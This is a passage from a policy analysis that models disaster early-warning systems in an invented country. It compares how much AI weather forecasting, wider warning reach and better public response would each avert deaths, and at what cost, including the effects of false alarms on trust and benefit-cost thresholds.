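The poll doesn't separate missed forecasts from undelivered warnings. The scenario table assumes that forecasters miss half of the disasters and that warnings of the other half reach 47% of people. Fewer than a quarter of people at risk would then get a warning, half the share in the poll.

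Suppose instead that 47% of all people at risk get a warning, as the poll found, and that forecasters still miss half of the disasters. Warnings must then reach 94% of people when a disaster is forecast, and the starting system averts 47 deaths. Raising the hit rate to 0.8 saves 28 more people, while raising reach and response to the better values saves 32 more, so forecasts and preparedness would matter about equally.

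The truth for most countries probably lies between these two cases.

### Whether AI could raise the hit rate to 0.8

How much AI could raise the hit rate depends on which hazards cause the deaths. The deaths and hit rates in this breakdown are invented, but the improvements are based on evidence about how well AI forecasts each hazard.

| Hazard | Deaths a year without warnings | Hit rate now | Hit rate with AI |
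|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | 110 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Flash floods and landslides | 70 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cyclones | 60 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Heat | 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All | 280 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

An overall hit rate near 0.8 is possible but optimistic. Better river flood forecasts account for 60% of the improvement, because Google's river model works where there are no gauges. A country whose disaster deaths come mainly from cyclones would gain little, since regional centres already forecast most of those storms for free. A country whose disaster deaths come mainly from flash floods would gain less than the table suggests, because there is still little evidence that AI can forecast sudden rain well.

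The hit rate also has to count deaths rather than events. Suppose that ordinary disasters kill 100 people a year and one great flood every twenty years kills 3,600, for the same average of 280 a year. Forecasters who catch 99 of every 100 events but miss the great flood have a hit rate of 0.99 by events and 0.36 by deaths. Real tolls can be far more uneven. Cyclone Mocha killed 145 people in Myanmar in 2023, according to the United Nations, about a thousandth of the toll of Cyclone Nargis fifteen years earlier. For a country like Myanmar, the most important question about an AI model is whether it would have caught Nargis, which a good average score doesn't show.

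### When false alarms cancel the gain

A weather service can raise its hit rate by warning more often, but this also produces more false alarms. In the third row of the scenario table, false alarms cut the share of people able and willing to act from 0.45 to 0.30, which removes nearly all the benefit of better forecasts. If the share falls to 0.28, no benefit remains.

A fall that large seems unlikely, though there is little evidence. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, cite a survey of 640 American students in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each one-point rise in the share of warnings that students thought were false. At that rate, $A$ would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 only if the false alarm ratio rose by about 64 points, for example from 10% to 74%. But students give up little by sheltering, so trust may fall faster where people lose pay by acting on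 a warning.

Sawada and colleagues built a simulation in which preparedness depends on people's memory of past floods and their trust in the warning service. Memory grows after a damaging flood and then fades. Trust grows after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. In one run, several false alarms within ten years reduced trust so much that the next big flood did more damage than it otherwise would have, despite a correct warning. In the simulation, a fairly high warning threshold is therefore better, even when acting on warnings costs nothing.

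They also found that trust matters more as forecasts improve. The formula for this country gives the same result, with each additional percentage point of $A$ saving 0.53 lives a year at a hit rate of 0.5 and 0.84 at a hit rate of 0.8. Trust mattered less in simulated places with frequent floods, because people remembered the floods and had more chances to see the warning service perform. The simulation's settings are assumptions, so it shows how trust could work but not how fast people lose it.

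Missed disasters can also reduce trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) reports that people later judged a 1976–77 evacuation justified even though the eruption never came, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. If the same holds for weather, $A$ could rise when a service stops missing half of its disasters, provided it doesn't do so by warning all the time.

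### How far cheap forecasts cut the bill

Ndlovu estimates that running an AI model costs about $20,000 a year. That is 0.2% of this country's $10 million. Ndlovu also estimates that seven countries could share one system for about $22,000 a year, or about $3,000 each. At these prices, the cost of computing need not keep a country from having forecasts.

Forecast production accounts for a tenth of the total cost, so making all of it free, including the work of the specialists who adapt and check the models, would save at most $1 million a year.

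| Scenario | Cost per death averted | With free forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $420,000 | $380,000 |
| Better forecasts | $260,000 | $240,000 |
| Wider reach and better response | $125,000 | $113,000 |
| Both | $78,000 | $70,000 |

Raising the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the cost per death averted by 37.5%, nearly four times the reduction from making the forecasts free. To match that through savings alone, a government would have to get almost everything in the UN plan's observation and forecasting budget for free, including weather stations, because that budget is 38% of the plan. So if AI makes a large difference to warnings here, it will be by catching more disasters rather than by saving money.

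### How much more reach and response could cost

Wider reach and better response avert 2.1 times as many deaths as better forecasts do. The system could therefore cost $21 million a year instead of $10 million and still avert deaths at $260,000 each, the same as with better forecasts. Phone alerts would take about $1.2 million of the extra $11 million, at the UN's price for cell broadcast. If a volunteer costs $200 a year in training and expenses, the rest would pay for about 49,000 volunteers, or one for every 400 people. Building shelters could use up the money much faster.

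This comparison uses the average cost of the whole system. A finance minister who already has the system will care more about what additional spending achieves, and by that measure better forecasts look much more cost-effective. Suppose that computing, specialists and local testing cost an extra $500,000 a year and raise the hit rate to 0.8. That would save 14 more people at about $35,000 each. Wider reach and better response would save 56 more, but they would have to cost less than $2 million a year to match that cost per life saved. They probably cost more, so the country should improve its forecasts first and then work on reach and response.

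### Property and needless evacuations

The estimate needs four more invented figures to cover property and evacuations. Disasters threaten 500,000 people a year and do $150 million of damage, about 0.5% of the country's GDP of $30 billion. A family that acts on a correct warning avoids 15% of its damage. With good forecasts, reach and response, the whole country would avoid about 9% of its damage, close to the estimates for Samoa and for European floods.

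The fourth figure is the cost of acting on a warning, $20 a person in lost pay and transport, whether or not the disaster comes. The table assumes three false alarms for every correct warning, about the rate for American tornado warnings, and six in the scenario with more false alarms. It values each life at $500,000.

| Scenario | Lives, $m | Property, $m | Cost of acting, $m | Benefit-cost ratio |
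|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Better forecasts | 19.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Better forecasts, more false alarms | 12.6 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Wider reach and better response | 39.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 63.8 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 2.3 |

The costs in these ratios include both the $10 million system and acting on its warnings. If extending the system's reach and improving the response doubled its price, the last two ratios would fall to 1.4 and 1.8. Free forecasts would raise the first ratio only from 1.00 to 1.07.

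In the last row, false alarms cost people $17 million a year in lost wages and bus fares, more than the whole system costs. No government budget includes this cost because people bear it themselves. Better forecasts become more valuable as more people heed warnings, partly because they spare more people from leaving home unnecessarily.

### The skill at which the system stops paying

The system pays when the benefits to people who act on correct warnings exceed their cost of acting plus the cost of the system. Each person who acts on a correct warning gains $224 in reduced risk of death and $45 in property, a total of $269. With $f$ false alarms for every hit, that person spends $20(1+f)$ dollars on acting. The break-even hit rate is

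$$H^* = \frac{\text{system cost}}{500{,}000 \times W \times A \times \left(269 - 20(1+f)\right)}.$$

For a country with good reach and response, the table doubles the cost of the system to $20 million.

| False alarms per hit | Break-even hit rate, today's reach and response | Break-even hit rate, good reach and response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 9 | Never pays | 0.81 |

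The starting system just breaks even, because its hit rate of 0.50 equals the threshold. A small rise in false alarms would cause a net loss, while an AI model that caught more floods would produce a clear net gain. The country with good reach and response would gain from warnings even if its forecasters missed two disasters in three.

These thresholds depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. At Hallegatte's lower value of $30,000, the benefit to each person who acts falls from $269 to $58, which is less than the $80 that person spends responding to one hit and three false alarms. The system's costs would then exceed its benefits even if the government got it for free. With today's reach and a hit rate of 0.8, it breaks even at about $340,000 per life. But people in poor countries also lose less pay when they evacuate. If acting cost $10 per alarm instead of $20, the starting system's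 break-even hit rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.41.

### How this compares with tenfold and sixfold

WMO's *Weather forecasts and early warnings* cites the Global Commission on Adaptation's estimate of $9 in net benefits for every dollar spent, which is the tenfold figure minus that dollar. A tenfold return would give this country $100 million of benefits a year, compared with $77 million in the best scenario. That scenario's benefit-cost ratio is 7.7 if the calculation leaves out the cost of acting on warnings, as Hallegatte's does, and 3.8 if the system also costs twice as much.

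Gains on ordinary days could close the gap. By Hallegatte's method, better forecasts for farmers, airlines and power companies could add between $7.5 million and $75 million a year to an economy this size. At the top of that range, the starting system would return 8.9 to one, again excluding the cost of acting, and most of that return would come from ordinary days rather than disasters. A gain of 0.01% of GDP would be worth $3 million a year, compared with $7 million for the 14 extra lives that better forecasts save.

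The estimate falls even further short of the sixfold figure. The latest version from UN News, 6.1, would mean that strong systems prevent 84% of deaths. In the invented country, the starting system prevents 8% of deaths. The best scenario prevents 46%, which makes the death rate 1.8 times lower than it would be without warnings. Even if forecasters caught every disaster, every warning arrived and everyone acted, the formula would give at most a fivefold difference, because acting removes only 80% of the risk.

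Ndlovu combines a cheap AI system with the sixfold figure to argue that the system could cut disaster deaths across Africa. If spending $20,000 a year cut deaths 6.1-fold in this country, it would save 234 people a year at about $85 each. Raising the hit rate to 0.8 and changing nothing else would save 14, about one-sixteenth as many. That is still cheap, at about $1,400 each if computing is the only cost.

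### Where AI changes most and least

AI forecasting makes the most difference in a country where alerts, volunteers and shelters already work but forecasts are poor. Suppose the hit rate there rises from 0.3 to 0.8, with 95% of people warned and 75% of those able to act. Better forecasts would then avert 128 deaths a year instead of 48, without any new sirens or shelters.

Few whole countries fit that description, since a government that can organise evacuations can usually organise a weather service too. Single hazards within a country fit it better. A coastal district may have shelters and volunteers because of cyclones, yet get no warning of river floods because there is no gauge upstream. An AI river model could give those volunteers flood warnings to act on. India's monsoon texts were a similar case in farming, since a good forecast was the main thing farmers lacked.

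AI forecasting helps least where forecasts are already good and few people receive warnings. If the hit rate is 0.8, only 30% of people get a warning, and 45% of those can act, the system averts 24 deaths. An AI model that raises the hit rate to 0.9 averts three more. Doubling the share warned to 60%, with the hit rate still at 0.8, averts 24 more.

South Africa in January 2026 was closer to this second kind. Ndlovu reports that the national weather service had correctly issued its highest alert, a rare Red Level 10. But the evacuation of Kruger National Park began only after the flooding had started, and rescuers had to bring out hundreds of guests. A second accurate forecast would have given the park no new information, though Ndlovu hopes that WhatsApp messages would also get to people the official warning didn't reach.

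Community studies from Malawi, Nepal, Brazil and elsewhere, collected in Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* (2026), often found that warnings existed but didn't give people clear guidance they trusted and could use. Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from the past in moving to the future*, concluded that more accurate forecasts are unlikely to bring major benefits until countries fix communication and response. The estimate for the invented country partly supports this conclusion, since better forecasts alone save a quarter as many people as better reach and response. But they still save 14 lives a year for a few hundred thousand dollars, which is a reason to improve forecasts while the slower work on communication and response continues.

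Other countries warn most people but give them little help to act. *Governing Anticipatory Action and Loss and Damage in Bangladesh*, which surveyed 390 people in a flood-prone district and a coastal one, found that over 80% had received a warning but only 8% to 12% had received help before the disaster. With $H$ at 0.8, $W$ at 0.8 and $A$ at 0.45, the formula gives 65 deaths averted. Perfect forecasts would raise that to 81, while increasing $A$ to 0.75 instead would raise it to 108. Money for transport and food in the days before a flood would avert more deaths there than a better model, although an earlier forecast would give officials longer to hand it out.

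A government can find out whether forecasting is the main limit on its warning system by reviewing its last twenty deadly disasters. For each one, it would record how many people died, whether a usable forecast existed in time, whether the warning reached the places where people died, and whether those people had somewhere to go. If most deaths came in disasters that nobody forecast but that an AI model run on the old data would have predicted, the next dollar is best spent on cheap forecasting. Running a model on twenty past dates would take one rented GPU less than a day.
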